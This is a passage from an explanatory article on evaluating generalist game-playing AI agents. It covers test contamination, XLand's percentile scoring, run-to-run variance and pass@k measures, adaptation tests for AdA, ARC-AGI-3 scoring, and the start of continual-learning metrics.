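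Neither agent's results in unseen games show how much its broad training contributed. To measure that, developers need to compare the agent with one that lacks this training. *NitroGen* compares its model, trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, with models trained from scratch. In unseen games, the video-trained model's success rate was up to 52 per cent higher. That figure is the largest relative gain, and it could mean a rise from 10 to about 15 per cent or from 50 to 76, so a reader also needs the two success rates.

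### What a pretrained model may already know

SIMA 2's Minecraft test is one case of what researchers call contamination, where material about a test gets into the training data. For a language model, that material can include walkthroughs, recipe lists and players' discussions.

Such knowledge is not enough to play a game. The SIMA Team gave Gemini models with no gameplay training carefully written instructions and tested them on tasks from the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 per cent. Training on gameplay clearly taught SIMA 2 to control a character. But a model can know the recipe for a pickaxe and still be unable to steer a player to the nearest tree, so the low scores do not show that SIMA 2 worked out for itself what the character should do.

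The SIMA Team chose *ASKA*, which first went on sale in June 2024, partly because it was recent. That reduces the risk of contamination but does not remove it, since some guides may have appeared before Gemini's training data was collected. The risk is greater for *Phantom Liberty*, because players have been publishing guides to it since 2023 and Lumine 2 is built on Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer language model from Alibaba. *Phantom Blade Zero*, another of Lumine 2's unseen games, would be a more informative test if it came out after Qwen3.5's training data was collected.

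Evaluators can also test for contamination directly by asking the underlying model about the game's quests and recipes before the agent plays. Better still, they can modify the game so that remembered advice is wrong, for instance by changing which materials make a pickaxe and showing the new recipe in a menu. An agent that relies on old guides instead of reading the menu will keep collecting the wrong materials. Changing the rules also raises the test to the third grade of novelty.

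### Is an unfamiliar game still too hard?

In 2026, the computer scientist Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued that AI remains poor at games it has not played before. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that a language model given such a game faces "almost certain failure". They argue that designers build games around human intuition and common sense, and that people bring years of experience with physical objects to a new game. One earlier agent, driven by a reward for curiosity, needed about four million keyboard actions to finish a game, or roughly 37 hours of continuous play. People usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues propose that an AI should play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no training on any of them and in about the time a person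 would take.

The prediction of near-certain failure is now too strong for agents with broad gameplay training. SIMA 2 can do some tasks in unseen games, and Lumine 2 makes hours of progress. Gemini's low scores support the prediction for language models without such training, at least for the 2025 models when they have to play from the screen in real time. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Togelius, commenting on SIMA 2, called playing this way "hard mode".

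An easier interface makes a large difference. In October 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft, from a randomly generated world to the defeat of the final dragon, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* describes them as general-purpose coding agents, not Minecraft specialists. According to PlayGround.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft*, they received positions, inventories and enemies' health as text, and acted by writing 2,783 short programs with an existing software library for Minecraft. They died 605 times, kept a shared memory of what had gone wrong, and rewrote their code. This is impressive evidence of planning and recovery from failure, but little evidence of how the agents would do in unfamiliar games, because few games have been written about more than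 Minecraft.

None of these results meets the standard that Togelius and colleagues set. Apart from whatever progress it made in unseen games, Lumine 2 has finished stories only in games it was trained on or in an expansion of one. Togelius and colleagues' argument about speed of learning has held up better than their prediction of failure. The human newcomers in the SIMA Team's test also failed most tasks at first, but they learned the basics within a few attempts. Zou's analysis of Lumine 2 points to a similar weakness. The agent's recurring failures involve memory and learning from context, and controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle.

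The proposed test has its own flaw, because the most popular games also have the most guides online. Adapting the secret method of Whiteson and colleagues could avoid this. An independent group could draw 20 games at random from those released after the agent's training ended, and tell the developers which ones only when testing began. The agent and a group of human newcomers would then get the same instructions and ten hours with each game, over several runs. The agent's starting score would show how far its existing skills carry over, and its improvement over the ten hours would show how its learning compares with the newcomers'.

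## Scoring an agent across many tasks

The simplest summary of an agent's returns on many tasks is their average, which misleads when some tasks offer far more reward than others. Suppose a perfect player could earn 850 on a task where the goal object lies beside the starting point, but only 50 on a task where the player first has to build a ramp. Agent P earns 850 and 0, and agent Q earns 765 and 50. P has the higher average, 425 against 407.5, although it fails the second task and Q does well at both.

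Dividing each return by the best possible return for that task gives a normalised score between 0 and 1. P now averages 0.5 and Q 0.95. In a large test, though, even an average of normalised scores hides failures, because scoring 0 on 20 of 1,000 tasks lowers an agent's average by at most 0.02. An evaluator could instead use each agent's worst score, but a single impossible task would make that 0 for every agent.

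### How XLand's measure works

In XLand an agent's return also depends on its co-players, and nobody knows the best possible return. Stooke and colleagues start from the agent's worst case. For each goal g, they average the return of agent π over many worlds, separately for each choice of co-players and co-players' goals, and take the lowest of these averages:

perf(π, g) = min over co-players and their goals of the average return.

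To estimate the best possible return, they use the agents they already have:

norm(g) = max over mixtures of known agents of perf(mixture, g).

A mixture picks one of several agents at random before each episode. Mixtures matter in games like XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, where a player earns reward for holding a coloured sphere only if its colour beats the opponent's. Suppose the winning colour earns 600. An agent that always picks the same colour, whether yellow, purple or black, has a worst case of 0, because some opponent always picks the colour that beats it. A mixture that picks each of these three agents with equal probability wins a third of the time against any of them, so its worst-case average is 200. No other mixture of the three does better, so 200 is the reference value.

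The normalised score is perf(π, g) / norm(g). An agent with a worst case of 150 in this game scores 0.75.

The final step is to sort the agent's scores on all goals and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 0th percentile is the agent's worst score, the 10th is the score it fails to exceed on a tenth of the goals, and the 50th is the median. One agent counts as better than another only if none of its 51 percentiles is lower and at least one is higher. The list stops at 50 so an agent cannot make up for widespread failure by excelling at a minority of tasks.

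### An example with ten tasks

Participation is the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. Suppose agent A masters six tasks out of ten and earns no reward on the rest, while agent B earns a mediocre reward on all ten. Participation is 60% for A and 100% for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised scores | 1.0 on six tasks, 0 on four | 0.55 on all ten |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 |
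| Participation | 60% | 100% |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0.55 |
| 20th percentile | 0 | 0.55 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.55 |

A has the higher mean and median, but B scores higher at the low percentiles. By XLand's rule, neither agent is better. That is reasonable as long as nobody has said what the agent is for. A company that needs only the six jobs A has mastered should choose A, and one that cannot predict which jobs will come up may prefer B.

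Under this rule, B would also not count as better if it improved to 1.0 on four of its tasks, because its percentiles up to the median would stay at 0.55. And because the rule compares sorted scores, an agent can rank above its predecessor after losing a skill. Suppose the old agent scores 0.2 at building ramps and 0.9 at hide and seek, and the new one scores 0.9 and 0.3. The new agent ranks higher because its sorted scores are 0.3 and 0.9, while the old agent's are 0.2 and 0.9. Anyone who cares about a particular skill has to look at the scores for individual tasks.

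During training, DeepMind applied a looser version of the rule. From the third generation on, its software compared agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent could therefore do worse than another on the hardest 5 per cent of goals and still replace it.

### Reading 95, 82 and 112 per cent

On the test set, the final XLand agent had 95 per cent participation, a 10th-percentile score of 82 per cent and a median score of 112 per cent.

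The median can exceed 100 per cent because the reference value comes from a fixed group of older players. The group included one player that never moved, one that moved at random, and agents from earlier in the project, some trained only on simpler games. The new agent was not in the group and could beat the group's best mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an agent that watches which sphere its opponent picks up and then takes the winning colour might earn 400 in its worst case, for a score of 200 per cent. If it then joined the group, the reference value would change and its score could not exceed 100 per cent. DeepMind updated the reference this way for the validation tasks that guided training, but kept it fixed for the test to compare generations of agents.

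A median of 112 per cent therefore means that on half the goals the agent did at least 12 per cent better than the best mixture of those older players. It does not measure how the agent compares with people or with perfect play. On the hand-authored tasks, no player can earn more than 900 per task, so the agent's average of 585 is at least 65 per cent of the best possible average, whichever players DeepMind used as a reference.

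Participation is a much weaker standard than either percentile, since an agent needs only one rewarded step to count as participating in a task. If the goal is to be near a sphere, passing within a metre of it for about an eighth of a second is enough. The second generation's best agent, trained to achieve goals and then undo them, had a participation of 91 per cent but a 10th percentile of only 23 per cent. Over the next three generations, participation rose by four points while the 10th percentile rose to 82 per cent. To interpret a participation figure, a reader also needs the figure for an agent that moves at random on the same tasks.

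Stooke and colleagues then removed the tasks they judged impossible, which raised participation from 95 to 100 per cent. Any agent would reach 100 per cent if its evaluator removed every task on which it scored nothing, so the new figure adds only the judgement that those tasks were impossible. None of DeepMind's agents ever scored on them, which supports that judgement, but the agents had similar training and may share a weakness. Many of the removed tasks required getting a co-player onto a particular floor. Finetuning showed that this is possible with some co-players, so an evaluator would have to check each combination rather than exclude the whole type.

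The fairest report gives participation both with and without the disputed tasks. The 82 and 112 per cent figures don't depend on the judgement about those tasks, because they include the failed tasks.

### Would the same method work again?

XLand's results describe one agent, the best from a single sequence of five generations. The shaded band on some of the graphs runs from the worst to the best agent within one population. Those agents copied weights from one another, so the band does not show how much the results would vary if DeepMind repeated the whole process. The comparisons of training methods in the later AdA paper are similarly limited because they use one seed each. A single training run is enough to support a claim about the agent it produced, but a claim that the training method produces general agents needs several runs with different seeds.

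Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that luck can have a large effect on scores. They tested five well-known algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games that gives an algorithm two to three hours of practice at each game. Most earlier papers had trained each algorithm only three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained each one 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score varied so much that an algorithm may be better than one that outscored it in published results. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Even when they compared an algorithm with itself, using 100 runs on each side, a difference of 20 per cent could appear by chance.

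Some of the published differences came from which score researchers chose to report. One team reported the highest score its algorithm reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues also used the highest score for a rival algorithm, it scored far above that team's algorithm.

The interquartile mean is the first of three recommended tools that work with about ten runs. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest, which limits the effect of extreme scores. On the game *James Bond*, for example, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50, where 1 is human level. In a set of 55 games, a score that high on one game adds more than 0.9 to the ordinary mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level. The median also resists extreme scores, but it varies more between sets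 of runs, and it does not change if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks.

The second tool is a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. Suppose each task has ten runs. For each task, a program draws ten scores at random from those ten, allowing repeats. It then computes the interquartile mean of the drawn scores across all tasks. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. With only three runs per task, the interval tends to be too narrow.

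The third, a performance profile, graphs the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. For agent A in the example, the share is 60 per cent at every threshold from 0 up to 1. For agent B, it is 100 per cent until the threshold reaches 0.55, then 0. XLand's percentiles contain the same kind of information with the axes swapped. The profile is the most useful of these tools for judging generality because it shows failures and successes together.

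The interquartile mean can mislead readers about an agent's generality. If A and B do each of their ten tasks four times, with the same result each time, A has 16 scores of 0 and 24 scores of 1. Discarding the lowest ten and the highest ten leaves six zeros and 14 ones, so A's interquartile mean is 0.7, while B's is still 0.55. A's lead has grown from 0.05 to 0.15 because the calculation dropped most of its failures. That is acceptable for comparing two training methods, but not for judging a claim of generality, because those failures are evidence against it.

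Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined published results on three other benchmarks. On six simulated robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with software-generated levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of being better on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40 to 50 per cent chance. On the full set of Atari games, the intervals for some supposedly better algorithms overlapped heavily with those of their predecessors, and the ranking changed with the choice of summary. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference between them.

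Their bootstrap redraws runs but keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test. To support a claim about a task distribution, an evaluator should also redraw the tasks. For XLand, that means redrawing whole world-game pairings rather than individual tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Training a large language model many times costs too much, so evaluators of language-model agents run the same trained agent repeatedly. These runs measure how dependable that agent is, but not whether repeating the training would produce a similar agent.

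*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that many benchmarks still give the result of a single run without any interval. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary from run to run. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination ten times at each of two settings on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent's score ranged from 28.8 to 32.4 per cent with nothing changed between runs. Depending on the combination and setting, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

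The gap persisted even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. Small differences in how the computers carry out the calculations can still change a word, which can lead to larger differences later. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

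Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. Their figures follow roughly from

n = 16 × (σ / d)²,

where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score from run to run, and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A ten-point improvement may be clear from one.

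An average success rate of 50 per cent could mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time on all of them. Two further measures separate these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

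where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages over tasks. The first agent has 50 per cent on both measures for any k. For the second, with k = 5, pass@5 is about 97 per cent and pass^5 about 3 per cent.

Real agents can have gaps nearly as wide. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9 per cent of the tasks, more than any other model, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 17.6 per cent. The choice of measure can also change which agent looks best. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, at 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came second, at 46.9 per cent, although it ranked fifth by average success rate.

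An average can also stay steady while the results for individual tasks change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Yet every tested model's average score barely changed when the evaluators repeated the tasks, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.

Estimates of pass^k are unstable when k is close to the number of attempts. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds on eight of ten attempts. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent and its attempts are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The formula is right on average over many evaluations, but a single evaluation of ten attempts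 can be far off. About one time in nine, the same agent would succeed on all ten, and the estimate would be 100 per cent. Evaluators should run many more than k attempts and report the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives a standard error for pass@k that they can use.

Consistency should always be read together with accuracy, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, and averaged it over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time gets 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall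 reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more tasks on every run, and the formula gives each of those tasks a perfect 1.

Repeating a task with identical instructions also misses some kinds of unreliability. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, many models' success rates fell, even though most of the same models coped well with faulty tools. A developer who claims that an agent is dependable should therefore test it with varied wording as well as repeated runs.

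The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. If a program such as a proof checker can check each answer, an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be very useful, and pass@20 is a fair measure of it. But extra attempts don't help if nothing can identify the successful one, or if a failure does lasting damage, as when a robot drives off a loading dock.

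## Testing whether an agent adapts to a new task

A test of adaptation must let the agent keep what it learns from one attempt to the next. Repeated runs that each start afresh measure reliability, not this kind of learning. The evaluator chooses an unfamiliar task and gives the agent one attempt. The evaluator then wipes the agent's memory and gives it two attempts at the same task, then wipes it again and gives it three, and so on. The world resets before every attempt, but the agent's memory carries over within each set, and only the last attempt in a set counts towards the score. For example, a corridor robot that remembers which side the charger is on scores an average of 5 with one attempt and 8 with two.

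### Luck, extra time and familiar tasks

An agent's score can rise without learning, most simply through luck. One test task for AdA, DeepMind's 2023 agent, has three spheres, and picking up the right one creates the object that brings reward. The player has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. A player who remembers earlier attempts succeeds a third of the time on the first attempt, two thirds on the second and always on the third, while a player with no memory succeeds a third of the time on every attempt. If the evaluator scored the best of three attempts instead of the last, the player with no memory would succeed in 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, of sets of three and would seem to have improved.

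An agent that plays for three minutes instead of one has more chances to find reward by chance, and it may benefit from having pushed an obstacle aside earlier. Resetting the world between attempts and scoring only the last attempt, which is no longer than the first, removes both advantages.

It is hard to tell whether an agent that succeeds at a new task has met that type of task before. Two test tasks for the agent AdA used the same world, with a black cube down a path to the left and a yellow cube down a path to the right. When AdA had only a few attempts, it scored lower on the task that asked for the yellow cube, apparently because training had left it with a habit of going left or preferring black cubes. An evaluator who used only the black-cube task would have mistaken this habit for skill, so it helps to test agents on pairs of tasks with opposite answers.

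DeepMind's team also wrote four tasks that look identical at the start but have different hidden rules, so a player has to experiment to find out which task it is in. In one, the player has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules make the task unsolvable. Even when it experiments, the player may be choosing among solutions it practised in training, which is a narrower kind of adaptation than working out a new one. Only tasks whose solutions were rare or absent in training can distinguish between these two kinds of adaptation.

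### AdA and the hidden rules

AdA trained in an extended version of XLand, where rules turn objects into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The software can hide all or part of a rule from the player. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at first. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player combines the right objects, and another destroys the ingredients. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. Unlike the 2021 XLand agent, AdA receives its latest reward as an input, so it can detect when something has worked.

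During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights. During testing, its weights stayed fixed and it had up to 13 attempts. The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, but with worlds and games kept out of training. To normalise the scores, the team finetuned a copy of AdA on the test tasks and divided each return by the best return that copy achieved. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did as well as the finetuned copy, not that it played perfectly.

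*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that extra attempts improved AdA's performance on over 80 per cent of the test tasks. The largest gain came between one attempt and two. The figure is not a success rate, because the remaining tasks may include some that AdA solved on the first attempt and some that it never solved. In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations in its early attempts. Once it found the right one, it collected the objects more directly, and with eight attempts it performed nearly as well as the finetuned copy.

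AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts, although a smaller version kept improving for more than half an hour when the team trained it on up to 24 attempts and gave it a longer memory. AdA also failed a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player must bring two objects together but destroys them by touching them. The solution is to push them with a third object, a situation that was extremely rare in training. AdA still failed after the team placed a human demonstration of the solution in its memory, whereas a demonstration of the yellow-cube task was enough for it to take the right path on its next attempt. This suggests that AdA could use its memory to select and adjust behaviour it had learned in training, but not to acquire a kind of tool use it had rarely encountered there.

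The team also compared ways of building and training such an agent. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into one fixed-size summary, adapted far less well than a transformer, which can access many separate past moments. Choosing practice tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random. To justify using only one seed per method, the team trained a smaller AdA with five seeds and found that the standard deviation of its median score was at most 0.04, well below the differences between methods. This is reasonable support for the large differences, but the check covered only one design, and a weaker method, such as training on random tasks, might vary more from seed to seed.

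### Comparing AdA with people

For the human comparison, 100 people played the 30 single-player tasks that the team had written by hand. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Because people remember earlier attempts, each player was given only one of the five attempt limits (one, two, three, five or eight) on a given task. This left about 19 players for each combination of task and number of attempts. The order of tasks varied between players to even out the effect of what they learned from earlier tasks.

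The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more attempts. On most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts. But the players reported lag, a delay between their commands and the response on screen, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore drew a second graph, dividing AdA's scores by AdA's own maximum and the players' scores by theirs. If the players improve from 0.2 to 0.4 and AdA from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, both go from 0.5 to 1 on this graph. It can show whether the two improve at a similar rate, but not which plays better. The division also corrects for lag only if lag lowered all the players' scores by the same proportion. If lag made them waste their first attempts, it would still distort the shape of their curve.

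Medians also hide differences between tasks. People solved Spacer Tool, which AdA did not, but only AdA solved a version of Small Workstation in which the player combines eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any over the edge. The team suggests that people found the controls too demanding. If so, that result reflects difficulty with the mouse and keyboard more than ability to learn, and a fairer comparison would use tasks that people can carry out easily once they know the solution.

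"Human timescale" describes only the time spent on the new task. Thirteen attempts of 40 seconds take less than nine minutes, and AdA needed about as many attempts as people did to make similar progress. Before that, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at normal speed, and had begun by imitating a smaller agent that had trained for another 25 billion. People also start with decades of experience of handling objects, though very little of it in XLand. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account what a learner starts with, so under that definition equal progress in nine minutes would not make AdA and people equally intelligent.

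A precise claim would be that, after training for 100 billion steps in XLand, AdA improves over its first eight attempts at 30 hand-written XLand tasks about as fast as people who have practised on 23 other tasks. That is impressive for an agent with fixed weights, but it gives no reason to expect AdA to adapt as quickly in a different simulator or with a physical robot.

### Wiping the memory

If an agent improves because of what it remembers, the improvement should disappear when the evaluator wipes its memory. A reset control tests this by running two copies of the agent on the same task, with the same time available, and wiping one copy's memory between attempts. The corridor robot averages 8 on its second attempt with its memory intact and 5 with its memory wiped, so remembering the first attempt raises its average by 3.

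AdA's single-attempt score shows how well it would do if its memory were wiped before every attempt, since each attempt would then be its first. The comparison could have been misleading because AdA receives the number of attempts remaining as an input, so it might have spent the first of eight attempts exploring and scored less than it could have. The team found that AdA scored almost exactly the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight.

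In 2021, Stooke and colleagues had used a reset control for a different purpose, to test whether the XLand agent could cope when its goal changed mid-episode, which had never happened in training. They chose 500 test tasks with inactive co-players and simple goals, each made of a single relation. Each episode lasted one and a half times the usual length. The agent pursued one goal for the first third, when its reward did not count, and a new goal for the remaining 900 steps. In the control, the agent's memory was reset when the goal changed.

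The two versions scored almost exactly the same. This shows robustness, because the agent stopped pursuing its old goal and the change did not disrupt its behavior. It is not evidence of learning, because the agent with its memory intact had spent a minute in the world and could have remembered where the objects were. If that knowledge had helped, this agent should have outscored the copy that had to look for them again.

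The agent may have remembered something useful even if the scores are equal. Its memory of the layout may have helped as much as traces of the old goal hurt, or the tasks may have been so easy that knowing the layout saved little time. To test for learning, an evaluator could use larger worlds and make the new goal an object that the agent passed during the first third but can no longer see. If the agent remembers the object's location, the copy with its memory intact should reach it sooner.

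Even a clear difference does not show what the agent has learned. The corridor robot may have stored the charger's position or only the last direction in which it moved. An evaluator can find out which by changing the task after the first attempt. For example, if the robot now starts on the other side of the charger, repeating the old direction will take it away from the charger.

### Adapting by further training

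To measure what finetuning adds, Stooke and colleagues compared three agents on a selection of the hand-authored tasks. The first started from random weights and trained on the task for 100 million steps. The second was the finished XLand agent on its first attempts, and the third was the same agent after 100 million steps of finetuning on the task. They expressed the returns as a share of the maximum of 900:

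| Agent | Average share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| XLand agent, first attempts | 39% |
| XLand agent after finetuning | 77% |

In the first row, the agents that started from scratch earned nothing on most of the tasks, so the earlier training clearly made the later training more effective. Without that comparison, the 77 per cent in the last row might only mean that any agent can learn these tasks in 100 million steps. The agents also play somewhat better than the percentages suggest, because 900 is a loose upper bound. Even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects and earns nothing on the way.

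The average return roughly doubled, from 39 to 77 per cent of the bound, but the reported average improvement was 340 per cent, probably because that figure averages the percentage gains on individual tasks. A rise from 50 to 500 on one task counts as a gain of 900 per cent, while a rise from 600 to 800 on another counts as only 33 per cent. The selected tasks also left plenty of room for improvement, because the agent started at an average of 39 per cent of the bound on them, compared with 65 per cent on the full set of 42 hand-authored tasks.

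Finetuning takes far more practice than AdA's adaptation. AdA gets at most 3,900 steps on a new task over thirteen attempts, about one 25,000th of the 100 million steps in XLand's finetuning. A developer with a fast simulator may not mind the extra practice, but a robot in a real warehouse cannot practise for five months before it starts work.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent recent test of adaptation is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions do not matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player had to discover earlier.

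The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers tried to keep agents from beating its games through luck or familiarity with similar games. They checked that a program pressing random keys for up to a million steps beat no level beyond the introductory one. They also avoided similarities to existing games and among their own games. According to the paper, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and another 110 are private and deliberately differ from the public ones.

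A high score on the public games is therefore weak evidence that an agent can adapt to a new one. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. In an early experiment, researchers built software around the model Claude Opus 4.6 to help it with three public games. The software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0 per cent with or without it.

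For the human comparison, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize counted only their first run, which it says measures learning and not memorisation. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Dropping the games that nearly everyone failed also favours people in the comparison.

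The score measures how many actions an agent needs on its first encounter with a game. For each level that the agent completes,

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median for the people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent, and if it takes twice as many actions on those levels it scores 10 per cent.

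An agent that completes all five levels with about 3.2 times the baseline number of actions also scores 10 per cent, so a reader needs to know how many levels it finished. The forum user momom2 objects that squaring the ratio lowers scores for below-human performance without good reason and makes the score informative mainly near human level. The foundation squares it because it considers half marks for twice the actions too generous. Both describe the formula's effect correctly, and publishing completion rates and action counts beside the score would answer much of momom2's objection.

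When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on private games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Other recent models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7 at about 10 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at about 6 per cent.

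The best models now learn these games in fewer actions than people do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

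The result depends heavily on what information the model retains between turns. ARC Prize tests models with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the first and 99.9 per cent with the second. The comparison works like a partial reset control, since the model is the same and only its memory differs. It measures the value of the extra memory, not of memory as a whole, because the notes remain in both cases. Because the harness can affect the score this much, two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of harness.

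Learning takes computation as well as actions, but the score doesn't include how much a model computes between moves. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The number of actions will matter most to someone who needs an agent to learn where every wrong move is dangerous, while the price will matter to someone who needs thousands of agents.

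Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games generated by software. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier sets of ARC puzzles. One model correctly used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although its instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the puzzles. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 could partly reflect similar practice. An evaluator could check by testing the model on equally simple unknown rules in another form, such as a text adventure or a simulated machine with unlabelled switches. A model that had learned how to investigate unfamiliar rules should still need few actions, while one that had mainly practised grid games should need many more.

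ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. The games are also turn-based, whereas Minecraft and ASKA, whose basics human newcomers learned within a few attempts, were played in real time in large 3D worlds. A model's lead in the grid games does not show that it would learn Minecraft or ASKA as quickly as those newcomers did.

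## Testing whether an agent keeps learning over a long run

AdA's 13 attempts at a new task took less than nine minutes, whereas a claim of continual learning can cover weeks or years. Few agents in use are built to learn for that long. Behdin and colleagues complain that developers usually train a reinforcement-learning agent, fix its weights and then deploy it.

In the standard test, the agent trains on a sequence of tasks, each for a set number of steps. After each task, the evaluator tests the agent on that task and all the earlier ones, without letting it learn from the tests.

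### Average performance, forgetting and transfer

Pan and colleagues set out the usual measures. Write p(i, j) for the agent's normalised score on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i. Suppose an agent gets these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

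Average performance is the mean of the last row. For N tasks,

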